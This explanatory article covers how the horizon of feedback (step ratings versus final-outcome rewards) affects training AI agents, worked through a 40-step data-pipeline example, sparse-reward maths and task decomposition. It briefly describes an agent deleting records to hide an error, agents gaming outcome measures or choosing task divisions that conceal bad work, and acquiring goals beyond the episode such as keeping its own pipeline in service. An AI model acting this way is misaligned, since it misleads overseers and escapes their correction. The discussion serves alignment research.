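# Training AI systems on short-horizon feedback or on long-horizon objectives

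## What the horizon of feedback means in training

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs commands, edits files, reads the results and chooses its next action, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

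Short-horizon feedback covers one small piece of the work and arrives soon after the agent finishes that piece. A long-horizon objective covers what the whole job leads to, and the score arrives only when the job is over. Developers can use either or mix them, and the choice matters more as jobs get longer. In late 2026, the longest jobs that agents complete would take a skilled person days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a few days for well-defined research tasks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured about a work week in November, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Agents don't reliably finish even shorter jobs. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

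### How a reward changes an agent

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state plus a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or time-out.

An episode consists of steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending when the agent receives either a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account in its next choice. A chatbot's reply is therefore a single step, however many words it contains, because nothing comes back until the user answers. A coding agent that runs a test and gets an error message has finished a step, even if it wrote only one line.

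A reward is a number that somebody or something attaches to a step. The agent need not see it while working; the training algorithm uses it afterwards. To decide whether an action at step $i$ was worth taking, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, usually giving less weight to the distant ones. The sum is called the return:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

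Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If an episode has three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first step earned no reward but is credited with 0.81 of the reward from the third step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected return.

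Suppose the agent attempts the same task eight times with $\gamma$ at 1, and three attempts earn 1 at the end while five earn 0. A common kind of algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average, 0.375. It makes every action in the three successful attempts somewhat more probable, in proportion to their surplus of 0.625, including foolish actions that happened to do no harm. It makes every action in the other five somewhat less probable, in proportion to their shortfall of 0.375. Over many thousands of episodes, these small changes add up to a large change in the agent's behavior.

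This process changes the model but not the harness, which is the software that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and restarts it after a crash. An agent's ability to complete long tasks may therefore not be due to training alone. Studies surveyed by Chen and colleagues repeatedly found that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

### A pipeline in forty steps

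Suppose an agent is asked to rebuild a company's data pipeline. This software collects records from sources such as the tills, the website and the warehouse, cleans and joins them, and loads them into the tables managers use for their reports. The old pipeline is slow, and half the people who wrote it have left.

The rebuild takes 40 steps. In each step, the agent writes or changes some code, runs it and reads the output. Natural checkpoints come every ten steps. The new pipeline should read every source by step 10, produce clean tables by step 20, join them correctly by step 30, and run on schedule from end to end by step 40. It is then tested on hidden data, a month of records that the agent has never seen and for which the company already knows the right figures.

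With an outcome reward, steps 1 to 39 earn 0. After step 40, a program runs the new pipeline on the hidden month and awards 1 if the figures match and 0 otherwise. A finer scale, such as 0.8 for getting eight out of ten tables right, would still count as an outcome reward because it depends only on the end result.

In step feedback, also called process supervision, an overseer scores each step. The overseer is the person, group or trusted system that judges the agent's work. Here it might be one of the company's engineers, scoring from 0 to 1. Step 4 gets 1 because the code handles the warehouse's two date formats. Step 7 gets 0.2 because the agent removed an error message by deleting every sale that lacked a customer number; a proper repair would have got 0.7. The company could instead score only at the four checkpoints, which would give the training algorithm four numbers per episode rather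 than one or forty.

### Four different horizons

People use "short-horizon" and "long-horizon" for at least four different quantities, and much of the confusion about this subject comes from sliding between them.

| Quantity | What it is a property of | In the pipeline case |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon: the number of actions, or the working time, that the task needs | The task | 40 steps |
| Optimisation horizon: how many steps' rewards, starting with the current one, training counts when it adjusts an action | The training algorithm | Anything from 1 step to all 40 |
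| Timing of the rating: whether the overseer sees a step's consequences before scoring it | The overseer's procedure | Score step 7 on reading the code, or after the hidden-data test |
| Reach of goals: how far ahead the trained system's own aims extend | The trained system | Unknown: the next error message, the final test, or next year |

The task horizon is the easiest to define, though people also confuse it with other concepts. Chen and colleagues separate it from context length, which is how much text a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, which is whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. An assistant that reads a 500-page contract and answers one question about it needs a long context for a one-step task. The pipeline agent could get through 40 steps with a short context if the harness keeps summarising the earlier work, though the summaries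 might lose an important detail. METR's "time horizon" is different again because it measures agents rather than tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent would succeed with a given probability, such as 50%.

Designers set the optimisation horizon, by choosing $\gamma$ or by cutting the sum of rewards short. Seen from step 1 of the rebuild, the final test lies 39 steps away. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 its reward keeps about 68% of its value at that distance; with $\gamma$ at 0.9 it keeps under 2%. At 0 the return shrinks to $G_i = r_i$, so that training adjusts each action by that step's reward alone. This is myopic training. The rebuild still takes 40 steps, and the agent still has to do all of them. (The independence has a limit, since the optimisation horizon cannot usefully exceed the episode.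 A one-step task leaves nothing further to count.)

Step feedback does not necessarily mean a short optimisation horizon, though people very often assume it does. Step 7 shows the difference. The deletion earned 0.2 where a proper repair would have earned 0.7, a loss of 0.5. But the deletion also leaves the tables looking tidier. Suppose the engineer, who looks only at the current step, therefore scores each of the next three steps 0.3 higher. The effect of these same scores on training depends on the optimisation horizon. If the horizon is one step, the deletion is a net loss of 0.5, and training makes it rarer. If it covers the whole episode without discounting, the sum is −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4, and training makes the deletion more common.

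Feedback also varies in whether the overseer rates a step before or after seeing its consequences. In foresight approval, the engineer reads the code for step 7 and scores how useful it looks for the rest of the rebuild, before anyone knows how it will turn out. In hindsight feedback, the company waits for the hidden-data test, finds sales 2% too low, and only then has the engineer score step 7. (Running the code on a copy of the data and scoring what happened there would also count as hindsight feedback, with simulated consequences in place of real ones.) Either rating attaches to the same step, and a designer can use either with any value of $\gamma$. But if $\gamma$ is 0 and ratings are given in hindsight, the later consequences of step 7 still affect its reward, because the engineer knows them when scoring it. Excluding them takes both a short optimisation horizon and foresight approval,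 the combination that Farquhar and colleagues propose.

None of these three settings determines how far ahead the trained system looks. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind much chatbot training, people judge single replies, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. The optimisation horizon is one step. Suppose a user asks for a twelve-week plan to move a firm's records to a new database, and the judges prefer the reply that puts the tasks in a workable order. Training has then rewarded thinking twelve weeks ahead, even though the optimisation horizon is still one step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained myopically can still follow a policy that works over longer stretches. They compare such agents with language models that learn only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) but still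 write coherent paragraphs.

The ability to plan is different from having distant goals, since a model can draw up a twelve-week plan on request without having any goal of seeing it carried out. An agent trained on the outcomes of 40-step episodes might also lack distant goals, having learned only local habits that happen to produce good outcomes, such as rerunning the tests after each edit and never overwriting a source table. Or it might have acquired a beyond-episode goal, one that extends past the end of the episode, such as keeping its own pipeline in service next year, even though no reward ever covered next year. A developer cannot infer from the discount factor which of these the agent has learned.

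The four can vary separately, but some combinations cannot train an agent. If the company has only the hidden-data test and sets $\gamma$ to 0, the returns for steps 1 to 39 are all zero whether the episode went well or badly, so the algorithm has no signal for improving those steps. A designer who wants a short optimisation horizon on a long task therefore needs feedback on individual steps, which someone has to pay to produce.

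### From process-based to outcome-based systems

The more familiar way to describe the choice is as a spectrum from "process" to "outcome". Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit, described it this way in their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. At the process-based end, people can understand how the task breaks down into parts, and they supervise the reasoning in each part directly. At the outcome-based end, an algorithm optimises the whole system at once and people supervise only the final results.

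Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish process-based from outcome-based systems by why people trust them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules it used. They had no record of similar telescopes to go by. People trust an outcome-based system because it has scored well before, regardless of how it works internally.

Having separate parts does not make a system process-based. Their example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games or hand-written rules. It contains three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all three together to maximise expected reward, so that network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a position on the board. Likewise, dividing the pipeline rebuild into four stages changes little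 if training adjusts the agent's work in every stage using only the result of the hidden-data test.

They expect most real systems to fall somewhere in the middle, and give the example of a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns to make decisions about trades, product launches and hiring from the returns that followed earlier decisions, so it comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine each one thoroughly. An intermediate adviser also imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but when several look equally good, it picks the one with the best predicted long-term results.

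The example also shows that moving from one end of the line to the other changes the size of the piece that people judge, when they judge it, and how far the optimisation reaches, all at the same time. The single line is fine as a first description of a system but less helpful to a designer, who can change any of the three alone. For instance, a designer could score all 40 steps of the rebuild and still optimise over the whole episode.

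Ought prefers the process-based end partly because it worries that capable systems will learn to game whatever measure of outcomes people use, and partly because outcomes are hard to obtain for some tasks. The company can run its hidden-data test in an afternoon, but nobody can score a thirty-year forecast, or a vaccine policy whose effects are decades away, quickly enough to train on the result. For such tasks, the only feedback available in time is a judgement of the reasoning.

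Stuhlmüller and Byun nevertheless acknowledged the pressure to optimise for outcomes. If a system starts with a sensible division of labour, tuning every part to raise one overall measure will almost always improve that measure, but the parts will gradually stop making sense on their own. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems and ended up with end-to-end training. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting proposed changes that would blur a component's role. One reader commented that the people maintaining such a system would have little reason to add that rule when optimising for the outcome works better. The reader suggested cost as a likelier defence, because sharing a general vision network among many robots is cheaper than training a new system end to end for each one. That seems more realistic, though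 it protects only the components that are worth reusing.

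## The cost of rewarding only the final result

The hidden-data test in the pipeline example measures whether the pipeline produces the right figures, which is what the company wants, and it runs automatically, without taking up an engineer's time. But using it as the only reward makes training expensive, and the expense grows with the length of the job. This expense has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

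### One score for forty steps

At the end of an episode, the training algorithm has a record of 40 steps and a single 0 or 1 for the final result. It must work out which steps deserve credit or blame, a problem researchers call credit assignment. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), which treats AI reasoning alongside other multi-stage operations, explains that this is hard because the learner can see what the agent did at each step but not whether it was right. The only evidence about step 7 comes from comparing the results of attempts that handled step 7 differently.

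Suppose the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a single wrong step fails the test. At step 7 it either deletes the sales that lack a customer number, which always fails the test, or repairs the code. An attempt with the repair passes only if the other 39 steps also go right, which happens 1.6% of the time. After 40 attempts with the repair and 40 with the deletion, there is a 52% chance that all 80 have failed, in which case the algorithm has no reason to prefer the repair. An engineer reading the code could tell the repair from the deletion after one attempt at each.

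Even when attempts succeed fairly often, the rest of the episode adds noise. In a 40-step episode, the return at step 7 covers the 34 steps from 7 to 40. If each step earned its own reward, and those rewards were independent with equal variance, the return would have 34 times the variance of a single reward, and only 1/34 of that variance would come from step 7.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured what such noise costs. Their toy environment showed the model a handwritten digit at each step and paid 1 for a correct label. The digits were unrelated, so no action affected any later reward. The experimenters nevertheless made the algorithm credit each action with later rewards, over a horizon $h$ that they varied from 1 to 256 by setting $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$. They derived that the variance of the policy gradient (the direction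 in which training changes the model, estimated from a sample of attempts) is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task, and $\Pi$ sets the scale of the noise that comes from crediting actions with rewards they didn't influence. The second term is zero when $h$ is 1, about 8 times $\Pi$ when $h$ is 10, and about 38 times $\Pi$ when $h$ is 40. Averaging over twice as many samples cancels out a doubling of the variance, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The number of steps the models took to reach 99% accuracy followed that pattern closely, though less well for short horizons and large models.

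By this measure, training on long horizons is practical. Going from 10 steps to 40 would multiply the amount of training needed by less than five. But every step in the experiment had its own reward, and the model never had to search for a rare success. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis leaves out exploration.

### When almost every attempt fails

On the same assumptions, all 40 steps go right in $0.9^{40}$ of attempts, or 1.5%. The kind of algorithm described earlier compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every score equals the average of 0, and the algorithm changes nothing. The chance that a group contains at least one success is $1 - (1 - 0.0148)^{16}$, or about 21%, so the company would run nearly four groups out of five without changing the model.

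Now suppose the agent starts from a correct state at one of the checkpoints, does ten steps, and takes a test there.

| | Whole 40-step attempt | 10-step segment from a correct state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.5% | 35% |
| Average attempts per success | 68 | 2.9 |
| Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | 21% | 99.9% |
| Entropy of the pass/fail result | 0.11 bits | 0.93 bits |

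Entropy is the average amount of information in the result. For a success probability $p$ it equals $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely. A 40-step attempt yields little information because its failure is easy to predict. Splitting the same 40 steps into four separate segments yields 3.7 bits, about 34 times as much, but somebody has to supply the correct starting states and the extra tests.

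Real agents depart from these assumptions in both directions. They sometimes notice a mistake and repair it, which raises the success rate, but mistakes can also make later ones likelier. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, gave a small language model chains of grade-school maths problems in which each answer fed into the next. The model solved 83% of single problems. Independent errors would have given it 69% of the two-problem chains and 57% of the three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. (It answered each chain in one reply, so these were stretches of reasoning rather than an agent's steps.)

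*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that a small untrained model chose the right next action 42.5% of the time on four-step tasks, given a correct start. Multiplying that rate over four steps gives an expected completion rate of about 3%, but the model finished 10% of the tasks. It finished none of the eight-step or sixteen-step tasks, so an outcome reward would have given it nothing to learn from on those tasks.

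Motwani and colleagues also calculated how fast the problem grows with task length. In their simplified model of training, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 40-step task needs about 24 times as many attempts per update as a 10-step task to give an equally clear signal, and an 80-step task needs about 1,600 times as many. This growth is exponential, whereas Hilton and colleagues found linear growth.

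A curriculum can avoid the exponential growth without scoring every step. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, always rewarding only the final answer. In their analysis, the number of attempts needed per update then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, as it does with a reward at every step. In the experiment, the untrained model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. Training on five-problem chains from the start lowered that to 1.5%, while the curriculum raised it to 9.8% with the same computing power. Sparse reward is therefore a stronger reason to avoid starting with long tasks than to avoid rewarding outcomes. The company could use the same method if it had plenty of small pipelines to start with, although it is harder to build a series of gradually longer tasks from real jobs than from maths problems.

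Longer tasks are usually more complicated too, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the two by building tasks that needed the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, which they attributed to exploration and credit assignment. Bundling several actions into one or breaking the goal into subgoals helped in experiments on Sudoku, sliding-block puzzles and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training.

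That kind of transfer isn't dependable. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, a model learned to complete every four-step task but completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. It learned by imitation rather than from rewards, and the tasks were different, so both results may be right. A company would still be unwise to train an agent on ten-step jobs and assume it can do forty-step ones.

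### Slow attempts and missing outcomes

Long attempts also take longer to run. If each step of the rebuild takes five minutes, a full attempt takes 3 hours 20 minutes, and the company pays for about 226 hours of agent time per success. Each success on a ten-step segment requires 2.4 hours of agent time, so one success on each of the four segments requires less than ten hours in total. Running attempts side by side shortens the wait, but the company still pays for the same number of hours, and a group comparison can't be made until the slowest attempt finishes.

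Developers therefore limit attempts, but an attempt can hit the limit before it produces a result to score. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which covers agents that search for information over many steps, describes attempts that run out of context before the agent gives a final answer. The algorithm then gets no feedback on the outcome, even if the search was going well. The remedy was a larger context budget and a rule that keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the most recent tool outputs in full. *KLong* (2026) first trains the model on pieces of long demonstrations, then gradually extends the time limit as training continues. A longer limit allows more attempts to reach the test, but developers also wait longer for every attempt that was going to fail anyway.

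For the long-range forecasts and policy decisions that concerned Ought, no practical time limit is long enough to see the results. A company could start a thousand ten-year forecasts at once and score them all in year ten, but if it trained the system on those results before starting a second round, that round would end in year twenty. Forecasts whose answers are already known are a partial substitute, but those answers may have been in the model's earlier training data.

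Ought also worried about which abilities would improve first. Outcomes arrive quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos, persuade someone in a short conversation or design a toxic molecule. If developers rely on outcomes to train AI, it may get very good at predicting what will happen in 30 minutes but stay poor at predicting what will happen in 30 years, even though society needs help with long-range predictions at least as much.

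### The argument that outcomes contain enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that for a broad class of problems, final scores contain enough information about the steps. They start with recorded attempts for which only the total score is known, and assume that the total is the sum of unseen step scores. They find the step-scoring rule whose sums best match the recorded totals, use it to fill in the missing step scores, and pass the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. This is like working out the price of milk from the contents and totals of many shopping baskets. The deletion at step 7 appears in some attempts and not in others, alongside different choices at other steps, so the method can isolate its effect if the attempts vary enough.

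Their main theorem limits the error. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected score, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the score that the fitted rule predicts, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring rules, which must include the true one. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The error contains $H$ raised to a fixed power and no exponential term such as $2^H$. This is what it means to claim that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon.

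$C$ expresses the data-coverage assumption as the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B at each of 40 steps. The recorded policy chose each with equal probability, the new policy always chooses A, and earlier choices do not affect the state. Then $C$ is 2. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards used the ratio for whole attempts, which here is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The theorem's main advance is to show that the much smaller per-step ratio is enough.

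The advantage shrinks if the state includes the full history. A language agent usually chooses its next action based on the whole transcript so far. If the state is that transcript, the recorded policy reaches "39 A's in a row, then A" only once in $2^{40}$ attempts, and $C$ is a trillion again. Coverage is a realistic assumption only if many different histories lead to practically equivalent states, such as clean and correct tables at step 20.

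The theorem also doesn't help an agent find its first success. In the pipeline example, the recorded agent finishes correctly 1.5% of the time, so $C$ is at least 68 for a policy that always finishes correctly, and it would be higher on a longer task. Process supervision faces the same $C$ in this comparison because both methods learn from the same recordings. In live training, though, step feedback improves the agent early on, so the agent gets further and the next batch of recordings contains more successes. The exponential penalty in Motwani and colleagues' analysis applies to an agent that must produce its own successes, so it is compatible with the theorem. Jia and colleagues also set aside how much computation the fitting takes, and the bound doesn't account for the time spent waiting for a score.

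A polynomial factor can also be large. To keep the error constant as $H$ rises, $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$, so going from 10 steps to 40 would take 64 times as many attempts, even with $C$ unchanged. This is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which analyses models that check chains of reasoning, derives a gap of about $n/\ln n$ between outcome and step feedback, where $n$ is the number of steps rather than attempts. It reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step chains, as the formula predicts, and describes the result as fully compatible with the theorem.

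For 40 steps, the formula gives a ratio of about 11, so with step feedback the company runs one attempt instead of 11. That saves ten attempts but requires 40 ratings, so step feedback saves money only if a rating costs less than about a quarter of a full attempt. An automatic check would easily be cheap enough, but an engineer's careful reading might not be.

Jia and colleagues concluded that any gap seen in practice probably comes from weak algorithms rather than a lack of information. The success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on whether its final answers were right, fits that view, and algorithms that spread credit over steps may narrow the gap further. They are probably right about tasks on which the agent already succeeds fairly often, but the data doesn't yet contain the necessary information for tasks on which it almost never succeeds.

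### Planning less far ahead with an unreliable model

An agent may also do better by looking less far ahead even with unlimited computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent plans by predicting the consequences of its actions with a model learned from data, it can get a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one people will judge it on.

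The reason is a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With a low discount factor, only a few policies could be the best one, whatever the environment is like. A higher discount factor adds candidates, which makes it more likely that one of them looks best only because the model is wrong somewhere. The pipeline agent might predict fairly well how a change at step 7 will affect step 8, but its prediction for step 40 depends on 32 further predictions. If the agent picks a plan for its effects at step 40, that plan may look better only because of one bad prediction.

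An agent that looks less far ahead ignores real consequences, so the best horizon is intermediate. According to *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate discount factors worked best, and that the best value rose as the model became more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) expresses the same trade-off in terms of an effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. Good prior knowledge of the environment lengthens the best horizon, much as extra data does.

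These results apply to agents that plan with an explicit, estimated model. A language agent trained directly on test results has no separate model of that kind, so the argument applies to it only loosely. Still, the argument weakens the assumption that the longest horizon would always be best if the company could afford it.

### The forecast that cost would rise with the horizon

In 2020, many people who thought about the future of AI expected long horizons to be a major obstacle. The best-known version of the idea is in Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, an attempt to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

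$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model uses per second of working time at human speed. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the working time needed to tell which of two similar models is better. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of these horizons needed for training, where $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Doubling $H$ doubles the computation needed for training.

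Cotra's median estimates ranged from about $10^{31}$ to about $10^{38}$ operations depending on the horizon $H$, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty. Cotra also gave a smaller example, a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, training it would take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost about $200 million.

The argument for a very long horizon was based on evolution. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that natural selection had shaped this ability over generations lasting months or years. If natural selection needed a whole lifetime to separate better learners from worse ones, a training algorithm might need as long.

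The same report gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can immediately reward behaviour that has benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Models might learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. The long-range part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes in games that lasted about 20 minutes, largely because its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

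Later work weakened the hypothesis but did not refute it. Hilton and colleagues replaced strict proportionality with a fixed amount of training plus an amount proportional to the horizon, and said it was unclear whether the fixed part is ever negligible on realistic tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, accepted that the rule might hold for training a model directly on a single task. But developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. Someone learning to run a company also gets much of the useful feedback long before the annual results. Other sceptics argued that most long-range planning is ordinary short reasoning about distant events, and that people are bad at long tasks too, so AI would have no particular disadvantage.

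By 2026, Cotra's forecast had turned out to be too slow. Its timeline centred on the 2050s, whereas *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The main error was in the growth of effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms). Cotra's figures implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved far faster than expected. Horizon length mattered less. Alexander thinks a horizon of seconds was too short and one of years too long, but leaving out these extremes hardly changes the forecast.

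Meanwhile, agents got much better at long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that the length of task they could complete was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. This growth doesn't refute the hypothesis by itself, since effective computation was growing at nearly the same rate. The measurements are also rough, because METR (2026) had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take.

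Developers first trained models to predict the next token, with feedback at every token, and added reinforcement learning when the models could already do much of the work. They didn't train agents from scratch on week-long tasks. This approach is close to what the Epoch researcher described, and it means that nobody used the full amount of compute that Cotra's formula gives for the longest horizons.

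The cost of the remaining long-horizon training is still hard to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that earlier studies, including the one by Hilton and colleagues, had not tested whether their fitted laws predict new results, and argues that no such law will hold for every environment. The company can't look up the cost of training its agent for a 40-step rebuild, but it can have the untrained agent try the job a hundred times. If 35 attempts pass the hidden-data test, the company can probably train on that test alone. If one or none passes, it needs shorter tasks, better starting points or feedback along the way.

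## Dividing a long task into steps that can be checked

To give the pipeline agent feedback along the way, someone has to decide where each step ends. The 40 steps of the rebuild follow the way the agent works, so they may be poor units for judging. The engineer may not be able to tell whether step 12 was sensible until the agent has finished step 15. Step 20 may take an afternoon to review.

### Factored cognition

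Factored cognition is the idea that long tasks can be divided into short ones that each make sense on their own. Ought treats dividing tasks this way as the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. Once designers have divided a task, people can demonstrate and rate the short pieces even if nobody can rate the whole.

Ought's example is a literature review for somebody deciding whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question (which kind of iron, what benefit, and what would settle the decision), then searches for papers. For each paper, the reviewer checks whether it studied this question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. The reviewer discards papers that fail any of these checks and summarises the rest. If none remain, the reviewer relaxes the question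 and searches again.

Most of these pieces are easy to check separately. A rater can tell in a few minutes whether a paper reports a randomised trial, without knowing whether iron supplements work. The conclusion is much harder to check against results, because someone who takes iron for a year and feels better can't tell whether the iron was responsible. The search is a weak point because the rater sees only the papers it found. If the best trial isn't among them, the answer can be wrong even when every later piece is correct.

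### Making the division

For the pipeline, the company would first look for points where the agent has produced something the engineer can test or read without knowing what comes next. The clean tables at step 20 qualify because the engineer can count the rows and compare the totals with the sources. If the engineer checked while the agent was halfway through rewriting a join, the code might not run, and the engineer could judge only what the agent intended to do.

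The next decision is how large to make a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Most environments offer a natural starting point, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request, but this can be too large, since an agent can write 3,000 lines of code in one turn. Farquhar and colleagues also want each step to be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage. A step in which the agent could overwrite the only copy of the sales records is too large, even if it takes one line of code. This limit may become a serious constraint as agents improve and can do more in a single step.

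The company also has to specify what each step passes on to the next. At step 20, this record would include the tables, the meaning and units of every column, the known faults and the decisions made so far. If the agent starts step 21 from this record alone, it won't have anything the record omits. The engineer who rates step 21 needs the same record, or they will have to guess what the agent knew.

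The task can be divided by the designer, the overseer or the system itself. A designer can do it in advance and test the checks before training starts, but knows the least about what the particular job will involve. An overseer can divide the work as it unfolds, but this takes more of their attention. Ought points out that the system can do it too, since dividing a task is itself a task. The overseer then has to judge the division as well as the work, and an agent could learn to choose divisions that make bad work hard to spot.

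How far ahead to divide a task depends on how predictable it is. Chen and colleagues report that plans made before an agent has tried anything often turn out to be infeasible, and that harnesses that divide tasks more finely don't always do better, because the guidance for a step may no longer match what the step needs. But replanning at every step can waste tokens. In a comparison they describe, on tasks that involved calling data tools, an agent that planned everything at the start and replanned only when necessary was as accurate as one that replanned before every action, and it used a third to a half as many tokens. For the rebuild, it would be sensible for the designer to fix the four checkpoints and for the agent to plan the ten steps between them, with the engineer's approval required for any change to the checkpoints.

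### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI tried this kind of division on a task that takes people a long time to judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an effort to train a model to summarise whole novels. A rater took over 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to write a summary, so rating whole summaries directly would have produced very little feedback.

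A fixed program divided each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 in an average book, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. After about three rounds of joining, one summary of the whole book remained. With each passage, the model also received as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that it had the earlier events of the story as context.

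People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide the preferences for RLHF. Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one to another. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which at the higher levels was a set of shorter summaries. They never had to read the whole book, and each piece of the task took them less than a fiftieth of the time a whole book would have taken.

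For the final evaluation, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but their average was well above the model's. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary that joined them, did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. The short pieces were similar enough that the training carried over to the rest of the book.

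Whole-book summaries nevertheless scored lower than any of the separate summaries they were built from. Raters took the summaries from the level below as the truth, so a mistake in the summary of one passage could reach the whole-book summary without anyone marking it. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original text might have reduced the problem. They also concluded that their smallest passages should have been smaller, because the model trained to imitate the raters' preferences worked less well on them than on shorter texts in an earlier project.

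The 2021 model could attend to only 2,048 tokens at once, so it had to work through a book in pieces. Newer models can take in a whole novel, which removes one reason to divide the task, but a rater would still need 12 hours to read the book.

### How errors multiply

If each step of the rebuild is right 99% of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result, all 40 are right with probability $0.99^{40}$, or 67%. Checks improve this figure by stopping some errors before the agent builds on them. Let $p$ be the probability that a step is right and $c$ the probability that the check catches a wrong one, and suppose that the agent redoes every rejected step until one passes. A step that has passed is then right with probability

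$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

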